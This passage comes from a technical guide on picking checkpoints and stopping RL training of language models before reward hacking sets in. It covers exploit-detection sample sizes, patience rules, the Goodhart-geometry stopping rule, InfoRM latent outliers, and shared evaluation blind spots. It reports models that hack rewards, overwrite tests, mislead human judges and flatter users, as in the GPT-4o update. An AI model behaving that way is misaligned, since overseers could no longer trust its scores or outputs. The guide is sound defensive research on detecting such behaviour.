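$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{n}, \qquad \omega^2 = \mathrm{Var}(x_A)+\mathrm{Var}(x_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B).$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the models' average scores on a given question, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much their scores vary across repeated answers to the same question. Neighboring checkpoints tend to score poorly on the same questions, which makes the covariance large and $\omega^2$ small. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the number of comparisons falls from 1,530 to about 765.

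Sampling several answers to each question reduces only the two $\sigma^2$ terms, so it can't replace a wider range of questions. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of supervised training for agents, had each checkpoint play 96 games eight times. It correctly calculated the uncertainty by resampling the 96 games instead of treating the 768 attempts as independent.

For the final choice between two checkpoints, raters can compare their answers directly. If preferences follow a single scale of quality, and one checkpoint beats the reference 60% of the time and the other 55%, the first should beat the second in about 55.1% of direct comparisons. Detecting that difference takes about 750 comparisons in total, against 3,060 when raters compare each checkpoint with the reference separately.

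Exploits call for a different formula, because the question is often whether they occur at all. If a checkpoint uses an exploit at rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no case of it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A sample of 500 responses with no exploit rules out rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. Prime Intellect's rarest planted word started at 0.16% and still reached nearly half of the stories within 100 steps. Ruling out a rate of 0.16% takes about 1,900 responses with no detected exploit, or about 2,350 if the detector catches only 80% of cases. The responses should also cover many problems, since 100 responses to each of 19 problems would reveal little about an exploit that works only on other problems.

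### Spacing the evaluations

When quality declines gradually, evaluations can be far apart. If quality follows Gao and colleagues' curve and KL distance grows with the square of the step count, then spacing evaluations so that each comes at a step count 50% higher than the last ensures that one of the evaluated checkpoints has at least 98% of the peak gain. About a dozen evaluations would cover steps 10 to 1,000.

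Evaluating fewer checkpoints allows a larger sample for each. With a budget of 10,000 responses, a developer could test 20 checkpoints on 500 questions each or five checkpoints on 2,000 each. At a pass rate near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions and 1.1 with 2,000. Closer spacing is mainly worthwhile when an exploit could spread between two evaluations. An automatic exploit count takes little compute, so it can run more often than the full gold evaluation.

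### When to stop

*Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of supervised training, distinguishes two ways to use the scores. In post-hoc selection, the developer lets the run reach its planned end and then takes the best checkpoint. In patience-based stopping, the developer ends the run after a set number of worse evaluations and takes the best checkpoint up to that point. The second method uses less computation but can miss a later improvement. Waiting for one more evaluation uses computing time but doesn't risk losing the best model so far, because the earlier checkpoints remain available.

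*EvalStop*, a paper at ICML 2026, tested a patience rule for cloud platforms where many customers share processors. The rule ends a run after $k$ consecutive declines in the evaluation score, keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other work. The standard setting was $k=2$, with an evaluation after every 15% of the run.

With this setting, 98% of the runs the rule stopped were hacking (precision). It stopped 99% of hacking runs (recall) and falsely stopped 1.5% of healthy ones. Stopping every run 65% of the way through caught all the hacking runs but falsely stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. A third rule, which stopped a run once its training loss levelled off, caught only 38% of the hacking runs and falsely stopped about a quarter of the healthy ones.

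A simulator generated the scores in this test, with no language model involved. Its designers built the hacking runs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through and then lose 0.10 to 0.30 points, and the healthy runs to keep rising to the end, apart from noise. The results therefore show that two consecutive declines are a good way to recognize a curve that rises and falls, but not how often real hacking produces such a curve. Hu and colleagues' coding runs, for instance, did not produce one. The simulation paper lists a test on real training logs as the main missing validation.

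The simulator is still useful for showing how the settings interact. The next table gives the results for different values of patience. Without a stopping rule, 34.5% of the computation was wasted.

| Patience | Runs stopped, out of 200 | Wasted computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 57 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 34.5% |

A patience of 1 wasted the least, but only about 90 of the 200 runs were hacking, so at least 30 or so of its stops must have been false alarms. With a patience of 4 or 5 the rule hardly ever acted, because the peaks came late and few evaluations remained after them. Patience and spacing have to fit the length of the run together. Changing the spacing while keeping a patience of 2 had a similar effect:

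| Evaluation after every | Computation saved | Reduction in average completion time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the run | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 11.6% |
| 15% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Noise in the scores made the rule less reliable. The second column below gives the number of pass-or-fail questions that would produce each level of noise at a pass rate near 50%, assuming the simulated scores run from 0 to 1.

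| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent number of questions | Precision | Recall | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

Real evaluations cover much of this range. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) evaluated fixed reinforcement learning checkpoints repeatedly and found standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.013 for its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, but 0.042 to 0.056 for its 4-billion-parameter model. A few repeated evaluations of the starting model are enough to measure this variation before the run.

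Precision also depends on how common hacking is. In the simulator, it was 99% when four-fifths of the human-feedback runs were hacking and fell to 89% when one-fifth were. If only one run in twenty hacked, a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1.5% would give a precision of about 78%.

### False alarms when a run levels off

The healthy runs in the simulator kept improving, which makes false alarms rare. Many real runs level off instead. *AIPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports that all its methods stopped improving after roughly 100 to 120 of their 200 steps. On a flat stretch, whether one score is lower than the last is a matter of chance. If the noise is independent, three scores in a row fall in descending order one time in six. The probability that a completely flat run triggers the rule at some point is then:

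| Patience | With 6 evaluations | With 20 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 52% | 97% |
| 3 | 11% | 47% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 11% |

Much training software counts evaluations that fail to beat the best score so far, and this rule stops flat runs even more often. Larger samples do not help, because some score is always the lowest, however small the differences. Stopping a flat run does harm only if the plateau is temporary, but either way the stop should not be counted as evidence of hacking.

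Requiring a minimum drop solves most of this problem. With 500 separate questions per checkpoint, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a developer might count only scores at least 6 points below the best. The developer can also settle a doubtful result without further training by testing the same checkpoint on new prompts. For an exploit count, this is much better than waiting for the next evaluation, because the exploit could become more frequent in the meantime.

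### Saving the checkpoints

Every evaluated checkpoint is worth saving, including those with poor scores. At two bytes per parameter, twenty copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 280 gigabytes, and LoRA adapters take far less.

Saved checkpoints allow tests that nobody planned during training. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released intermediate checkpoints. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 13 of them, from step 50 to step 1,375, along with the final model and two checkpoints from before reinforcement learning. It gave all 16 the same 76 tasks to see whether a tendency to pursue goals such as gaining resources changed during training. A developer who discovers an exploit late in a run can likewise test earlier checkpoints to find out when it began.

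### Why the best score is too high

If twenty checkpoints are equally good, their measured scores still differ, and the highest exceeds the true value by about 1.9 standard errors on average. The excess is about 1.5 standard errors for ten checkpoints and about 1.2 for five. The next table shows the size of the problem at a true pass rate of 50%. The margins in the second column come from Verma.

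| Questions per checkpoint | 95% margin of error | Average excess of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | 15.6 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 9.3 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 3.0 points |

These figures assume that errors are independent across checkpoints. When all checkpoints answer the same questions, they share part of the error, and that part does not affect their ranking. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess at 500 questions drops from 4.2 to about 3 points.

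Verma first chose checkpoints of his search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. The one he favored scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions and 41.7% on a set of factual questions. On 500 questions from each set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The drops are about 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors of the small test, and choosing among a handful of similar checkpoints could produce drops of this size. His preferred training recipe still scored best in its family, but some neighboring checkpoints changed rank.

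The excess can be small. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checked for it by splitting 100 prompts into random halves 200 times, each time choosing among eight checkpoints on one half and scoring the chosen checkpoint on the other. The held-out scores came within 0.003 of the reported ones in every setting.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score is reasonable, since a better checkpoint is always more likely to score highest. But it is misleading to report the winning score as the model's true quality, or to compare it with the score of a model that wasn't selected this way. Testing every pair of checkpoints for significant differences can also mislead. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, and at the 5% level about nine or ten pairs would appear different even if all the checkpoints were equal. *evalci* adjusts its results for the number of comparisons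 to prevent this.

Near-ties also need a rule. *PragReST* (2026), which saved a checkpoint after every optimization step, broke exact ties by choosing the later checkpoint, because it had learned more from the training signal. When reward hacking is the concern, that extra learning is a reason to prefer the earlier one. A sensible rule is to take the earliest checkpoint whose gold score is within one standard error of the best and whose exploit rate is under the limit.

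It also helps to check whether selection improved on keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes this comparison for its selection rules. The same baseline suits reinforcement learning, as long as the last checkpoint's exploit count is acceptable.

### Confirming the winner

The confirmation test needs prompts that were not used for training, early stopping or checkpoint selection. For example, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared the starting model and five later checkpoints on 150 development items, chose checkpoint 100, and only then scored it on 945 separate items.

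*ReSI-Math* (2026) took its 192 selection problems from the same two benchmarks it used for its main results. The paper acknowledges that this overlap may make the results slightly too favorable, and also reports them without those problems.

For a run at risk of reward hacking, the confirmation should repeat the gold evaluation and the exploit count on both the winning checkpoint and the starting model. Comparing the two shows whether training helped at all. The winner's gold score will probably fall somewhat. A drop of a few points is no reason to reject the checkpoint if selection could have inflated its first score by that much.

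If the selected checkpoint fails on fresh data, testing the second-best one on the same data turns that data into another selection set. The developer can avoid this by choosing two or three checkpoints in advance and testing them together, with a correction for the extra comparisons. Otherwise, the next checkpoint must be tested on new prompts.

### What developers report doing

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that most papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards do not state how they chose their checkpoints. The paper scored 24 training runs under three selection rules to see how much the choice matters. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised average scores by 1.98 points for existing methods and 1.71 points for the paper's own, compared with using the same training budget for every run. It raised the average by only 0.52 points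 compared with using each run's single best checkpoint. The leading methods stayed ahead under all three rules, but the order changed in several cases where methods were less than a point apart.

Most papers that state a rule for choosing a checkpoint take the one with the highest validation score. *AIPO* held out part of its training data, tested every method on it every ten steps and applied the same rule to all of them. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) did much the same for agents that work in a computer terminal. It notes that a method whose training later deteriorates can still get a good result from an earlier checkpoint, so it analyzes the full training curves separately. A developer comparing learning rates should also do this, since the selected models alone may not show that one rate led to hacking in most runs.

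In both cases the validation tasks came from the same pool as the training tasks. *PragReST* generated fresh examples for selection but graded them with the same judge that provided the training reward. These procedures guard against overfitting to particular problems, but a checkpoint that exploits the grader could still be selected.

Larger teams tend to combine scores with human inspection. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) chose candidates at the preference-training stage, before reinforcement learning, by varying the learning rate and the amount of data, comparing the results on a suite of evaluations, and then examining each checkpoint by hand in "vibe-tests". They also found early stopping important at that stage. Lambert adds that the team released a checkpoint with higher scores in math, code and reasoning rather than one of those that did best on chat benchmarks scored by a language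 model. For reinforcement learning, the team compared datasets by tracking downstream evaluations over the first 500 to 1,000 steps.

A checkpoint can also be chosen before reinforcement learning begins. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, chooses the supervised checkpoint to start from by how often each candidate gets at least one correct answer in several attempts, because this better reflects the candidate's potential. This test does not measure the exploit rate, which would be useful to check at the same point because Khalifa and colleagues found that supervised training can make a model much more prone to hacking later.

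Tests on real workloads can justify choosing a checkpoint that doesn't score best on held-out metrics. *Paritok-4B* (2026), which describes a model that shortens the context given to coding agents, compared the model's last five supervised checkpoints on 100 held-out examples. The final checkpoint matched the reference answers most closely, but the developers released the one from step 2,000 because only it passed all four tests on real workloads.

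*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the opposite conflict, which arose with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI reviewed the candidate model with automatic evaluations, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts, and a trial with a small share of users. The automatic results generally looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. It then committed to blocking future launches over behavior problems based on such qualitative warnings, even when the metrics look good. Applying this to checkpoint selection means deciding before the run which objections from human testers can reject the checkpoint with the highest score.

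## Stopping without a gold evaluation

A developer may have no trustworthy gold evaluation, or may be unable to run one at every checkpoint. Two methods can partly replace it. The first is a stopping rule with a mathematical guarantee, which depends on an assumption about how wrong the proxy reward can be and is hard to apply to language models. The second is a statistic that shows when a model's responses start to look unusual to a reward model, though the evidence for it relies heavily on GPT-4's judgment.

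### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why true reward can rise and then fall. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and has a finite number of actions, such as a robot on a grid. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For every state $s$ and action $a$, they add up how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting less:

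$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The list of all these frequencies is a point in a space with one dimension per state-action pair. If $R$ lists the reward for each pair, the policy's expected total reward is

$$J_R(\pi) = \eta^{\pi}\cdot R,$$

so a reward is a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

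The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. Some parts of a reward don't affect how it ranks policies, such as a bonus that every action earns equally. Karwowski and colleagues remove these parts by projecting the reward onto the directions in which policies can differ, and write the result as $MR$. The angle between two projected rewards measures how much they disagree, and at 0° they rank all policies identically.

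If training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it first moves straight along the projected proxy. The true reward rises too if its angle to the projected proxy is less than 90°. Eventually the path meets a side of the polytope, where the frequency of some action has fallen to zero and can't go lower. Training then moves along that side, in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

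For example, let the proxy point east and the true reward point 30° south of east. If a side turns the path to 70° north of east, the path is 100° away from the true reward. With both rewards scaled to length 1, each unit of movement raises the proxy by 0.34 and lowers the true reward by 0.17. Each additional side the path meets can turn it further from the proxy, so the true reward becomes more likely to decline the longer training continues.

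### When to stop

The developer doesn't know the true reward but may be willing to assume that it lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert MR_1\rVert .$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the movement and the proxy, this gain equals $\lVert MR_1\rVert\cos\varphi$. In the worst case, the direction of the true reward is a further $\theta$ from the movement, on the far side of the proxy. The true reward then falls if $\varphi+\theta$ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$.

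The slope can't exceed $\lVert MR_1\rVert$, which it reaches when training moves straight along the proxy. With a bound of $\theta=30°$, the sine is 0.5, so training should stop when the slope drops below half its maximum. If the maximum is 2 and successive stretches of training have slopes of 2.0, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8, the developer keeps the policy from before the last stretch. Training would stop below 17% of the maximum slope with a bound of 10°, and below 87% with a bound of 60°.

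Karwowski and colleagues prove that this choice has the best worst-case true reward of any policy in the run, provided the slope only decreases during training. This condition holds for the idealized training above, and they expect it to hold approximately for most algorithms. If the condition fails, the rule still prevents a decline in true reward but may stop at a worse point than necessary. The paper's pseudocode appears to have the inequality reversed, so implementations should follow this formula instead. As written, the pseudocode continues only while the slope is at or below the threshold, which would normally stop a run before any training.

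### The cost of caution

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and decision trees with at most a few hundred states. They made proxies by blending each true reward with a second random one. They increased optimization by solving for less and less random policies, so they did not train a neural network by gradient descent. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

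The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it also gave up a lot of true reward:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Decision tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grid with rewards at the end | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

The ranges cover two ways of controlling the amount of optimization. Much of the lost reward comes from the four-fifths of cases in which true reward never fell, where stopping early could not help. The rule also guards against the least favorable true reward within the angle. In the compass example, a true reward 30° north of east would have kept rising by 0.77 per unit of movement, but the rule would have stopped the run anyway.

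Even when true reward did fall, stopping often lost more reward than it saved. The paper fits a line to those cases, and the loss from stopping reaches zero at a drop of about 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst policy and the best. For smaller drops, the agent would on average have done better by ignoring the rule. The results vary widely around the line, but they support the paper's advice that the method suits settings where avoiding a decline is essential.

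### If the assumed angle is too small

The guarantee holds only if $\theta$ is at least as large as the real angle, which the researchers could calculate in their tests because they had made both rewards. If $\theta$ is too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Suppose a developer assumes 10° when the real angle is 30°. Along a path 75° from the proxy, the proxy reward rises at 26% of its maximum slope, above the 17% threshold, so training continues. But the true reward may be 105° from that path, and it would then fall for as long as training follows the path.

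Choosing a large angle $\theta$ to be safe makes the rule stop sooner and lose more reward. The paper suggests estimating $\theta$ from the reward-learning method and the amount of data behind it, or measuring it with an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgment. The second option still requires a gold evaluation, but only once, to judge the proxy, rather than at every checkpoint.

Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a way to collect such judgments only when they are needed. Training runs until the rule would stop it, and experts then provide a more accurate proxy, with a smaller angle to the true reward. The researchers prove that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward if the angle keeps shrinking towards zero, but they did not test it on a language model.

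### Applying the rule to a language model

The frequencies are easy to calculate for a small grid but not for a language model. If a whole response counts as one action, $\eta$ needs an entry for every possible response to every prompt. The paper suggests estimating the frequencies by sampling, but warns that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. The noise would be severe for a language model. Two samples of 1,000 responses from the same model, with no response repeated, would appear to be 0.045 apart even though the real distance is zero.

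The angle is also a poor measure of a reward model's accuracy. With whole responses as actions, the projection subtracts the average reward for each prompt and gives every possible response equal weight. Gibberish responses vastly outnumber sensible ones, so they would largely determine the angle, even though no reasonable model would produce them. A proxy could have a large angle even if it ranked all the sensible responses correctly, or a small angle even if it ranked them badly.

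The stopping rule can also let training continue until every response is an exploit. Suppose a coding problem has three possible responses: an honest solution, a failed attempt and an exploit. The proxy gives 1 point for the honest solution and the exploit, while the true reward gives 1 point only for the honest solution. The angle between the two rewards is 60°, so the threshold is 87% of the maximum slope. Training that replaces failed attempts with the exploit has a slope of exactly 87%, so the rule allows it to continue until no failed attempts remain. The guarantee that true reward won't fall still holds, because true reward stays at zero throughout.

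A developer who assumed 65° would stop that run immediately. But training that replaced failed attempts with honest solutions has the same slope, so the rule would stop that too. The proxy reward and the distance moved are identical in both cases, so no rule based on them alone could tell the two apart.

Later work puts a similar assumption into the training objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the true reward has at least a given correlation with the proxy. Among the rewards that meet this condition, an adversary picks the one on which the current policy does worst, and training improves the policy on that reward. The paper reports better worst-case reward in five environments modeled on real-world problems. Karwowski and colleagues had earlier derived a comparable objective for their angle bound. Both methods are meant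 to produce a policy that does well under many possible rewards, not to determine when to stop an ordinary training run.

### Outliers inside a reward model

The second substitute comes from inside a reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built one that compresses each prompt and response into a short vector before scoring it. The vector should keep what helps predict human preferences and discard the rest, such as length for its own sake. If $X$ is the text, $Y$ the human preference and $S$ the vector, training maximizes

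$$I(S;Y) - \beta\,I(X;S\mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards useful information and the second penalizes everything else. In their tests, vectors of 128 numbers and a $\beta$ of 0.1 worked best.

The space of these vectors is the model's **latent space**. The researchers plotted a chat model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning in this space and asked GPT-4 to label the hacked ones. The instructions listed excessive caution, answers that missed the user's intent, and long stretches of repetitive text as signs of hacking. Most of the hacked responses lay far from the starting model's responses, while normal responses stayed close to them. The pattern held across 16 datasets.

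This did not work with an ordinary reward model, whose latent space is more spread out and contains outliers that are not hacked. But a separate model can do the monitoring. The researchers trained chat models against a standard reward model and used InfoRM's latent space to detect the outliers.

### From outliers to a stopping rule

To track the outliers during training, the 2024 paper groups the current responses into clusters and measures the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the starting model. It multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds up the results to get an index. In a run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

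The stopping rule compares each change in the index with the average of all earlier changes. If $C_t$ is the index at evaluation $t$ and $\Delta_t=|C_t-C_{t-1}|$, training stops when

$$\frac{\Delta_t}{\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\Delta_i} > 10 .$$

For instance, if earlier changes averaged 20, a change of more than 200 would end the run. The developer should then go back to a checkpoint from before the jump, because the newest checkpoint already produces the outliers.

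The rule is designed to detect a sudden change and can miss steady growth, because large recent changes raise the average. If every change were twice the previous one, the rule would not stop the run until the eleventh evaluation, when the latest change would be about 1,000 times the first. A large fall in the index would also stop the run. The appendix describing the rule gives no results for runs stopped this way, and Miao, Zhang and colleagues list the delay in detection as a limitation.

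Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replace the clusters with a test of each response. They calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting model's vectors, then measure how far a new vector $s$ lies from them:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the starting model's responses vary little. If those vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. The method flags a response when this probability is below 1%. For a vector of 128 numbers, $D^2$ averages 128 and the cutoff is about 168.

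With a standard reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The paper recommends this share as a signal for early stopping. To set a threshold, a developer could start from the 1% of ordinary responses that the test should flag by chance. In a sample of 500, that is about 5 responses, and the test would flag 12 or more by chance only about once in 200 evaluations. Real vectors won't be exactly normally distributed, so it is safer to measure the usual share on fresh responses from the starting model.

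### What the win rates measure

The 2025 paper also trained Meta's Llama2-7B model with different reward models and had GPT-4 compare the responses. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for InfoRM against a standard reward model.

| Test prompts | Against standard training without a KL penalty | Against standard training with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 |
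| Anthropic-Harmless | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
| AlpacaFarm | 55.1 / 29.3 / 15.6 | 45.2 / 34.9 / 19.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 65.1 / 27.7 / 7.2 | 39.6 / 35.8 / 24.6 |

InfoRM won more often than it lost in every comparison, but adding a KL penalty to standard training removed much of InfoRM's lead on the two sets of safety prompts. Penalizing the Mahalanobis distance when training with InfoRM restored some of that lead. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM with this penalty won 42.8% of comparisons against standard training with a KL penalty and lost 16.1%.

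These figures come from a different training method and don't show how well latent outliers work as a stopping signal. The standard runs without a KL penalty got worse late in training, so an earlier checkpoint might have narrowed the gap. A fairer test of stopping would compare InfoRM with the best checkpoint of each standard run, and compare that checkpoint with the one the outlier rule selects.

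The 2024 paper shows that lowering the learning rate was no substitute for InfoRM. It compares InfoRM with three runs that trained Vicuna-7B, another chat model, against a standard reward model at different learning rates. On Anthropic-Helpful, InfoRM won 64.1% of comparisons against the run at 0.0000001, 54.5% against the run at 0.0000005 and 59.9% against the run at 0.000001. The run at the lowest rate may not have learned enough, although the win rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

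GPT-4 both labeled responses as hacking or normal and chose the winner of each comparison. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reduce bias from answer order, but this doesn't correct errors in its standards. If GPT-4 missed an exploit, it would label those responses normal, and a latent test that also missed them would look accurate. It might even count the exploit as an improvement when choosing the winner.

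Some of the evidence for InfoRM avoids this problem. In simulations, Miao, Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluation and trained smaller proxies on its labels. The gold score eventually fell with a standard proxy but kept rising with InfoRM, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These results support InfoRM as a reward model. Outlier-based stopping would also need evidence that the index jumps near the peak of the gold score, but the published index curves appear to come from runs without a gold model.

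The outlier test also depends on hacked responses looking different from anything the starting model wrote. That is plausible for repetition and needless refusals, but code that overwrites a test could resemble ordinary code. If the starting model already used the exploit, the reference sample would include it. Real improvement could also trigger the outlier test if the model learned to write answers that the starting model never produced.

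An alarm is therefore most useful for triggering human review. If the share of flagged responses rises, the developer can pause the run and have people read some of the flagged responses next to earlier answers to the same prompts. They should also read a random sample of unflagged responses, because an exploit that looks ordinary will appear only there.

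## When the held-out evaluation shares the reward's blind spots

Stopping on a gold evaluation works only if the evaluation's score falls when hacking makes the model worse. The score may not fall if the evaluation has a **shared blind spot**, an error it shares with the proxy reward. For example, a reward model and a human judge may both favor confident answers, or two sets of unit tests may both leave out large inputs. Both scores then rise, and the developer keeps a checkpoint that hacks.

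### How much credit the exploit gets

Suppose using an exploit in every response lowers true quality by $c$ points, and the evaluation wrongly gives the exploit $w$ points of credit. If nothing else about the model changes, the measured score changes by $w-c$.

Suppose the held-out evaluation shares the reward's blind spots, and its score rises by 2 points as the model gets worse. A patience rule, which stops training when the score stops improving, never stops the run, and the checkpoint with the highest score is the one that hacks most. No stopping rule that relies on this score can fix the problem, and larger samples only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

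With $w=6$, the score falls by 4 points, which is the right direction, but a small evaluation may miss the drop. With a separate set of 500 questions for each checkpoint, 4 points is little more than one standard error of the difference, and a stopping rule that ignores drops smaller than 6 points would let the run continue.

Honest learning can hide the decline completely. If it adds $g$ points over the same stretch of training, true quality changes by $g-c$ and the measured score by $g+w-c$. The model gets worse while its score rises whenever

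$$g < c < g+w.$$

With $g=5$, $c=10$ and $w=6$, the model loses 5 points of true quality and its score goes up by 1.

A second evaluation with a different $w$ can expose the exploit. Real changes in quality affect both scores equally, so the exploit changes the gap between them by $w_1-w_2$. If one evaluation gives the exploit 12 points and the other gives it none, their scores move 12 points apart. If both give it 12 points, the gap stays the same, so agreement between evaluations doesn't rule out an exploit that fools both.

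### Wrong answers that convince people

Human judgment is the usual gold evaluation for chat models, but reward models learn from human judgments and can pick up the same weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could raise people's approval of a model's answers without making the answers more correct.

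The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. It was trained once with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and once with one fitted to general chat preferences. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each. In a pilot study, people checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated better with people's verdicts than the full set of tests did (0.59 against 0.49).

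Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had written them.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
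|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In terms of the model above, $c$ was close to zero and $w$ was between about 6 and 14 points. A developer who relied on human approval would have preferred the trained model every time and thought it had become more accurate.

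In the programming task, some wrong programs from the trained model passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first one. Training had never used the students' tests, but they were simple in the same way as the tests in the reward. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing. They spent slightly longer on these programs, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

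The reading results need more caution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of what the study found. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not check an answer against it. The model being trained was given only a short extract, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these extracts lacked enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

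Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving the full passage to both the trained model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They also ran a version that kept their other changes but restored both flaws, giving the trained model short extracts and the reward model no passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the hacking depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. The original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often have to work without the full context.

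The reading task is thus weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it is a useful example of a shared blind spot. The reward models could not see the passage, and the human judges had three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people more than ten minutes to read. Both probably had to rely heavily on how convincing the argument sounded.

### The GPT-4o update

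A similar overlap may have contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The trial with a small share of users measured thumbs ratings, direct preferences between answers, and usage. Some of the reactions that counted as success were therefore the same ones that the new reward encouraged. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

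The automatic evaluations failed for a different reason. They covered areas such as math, coding and chat, but none of the evaluations for the launch tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An evaluation that never tests a behavior gives the same score with or without it, which amounts to $w=c$. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

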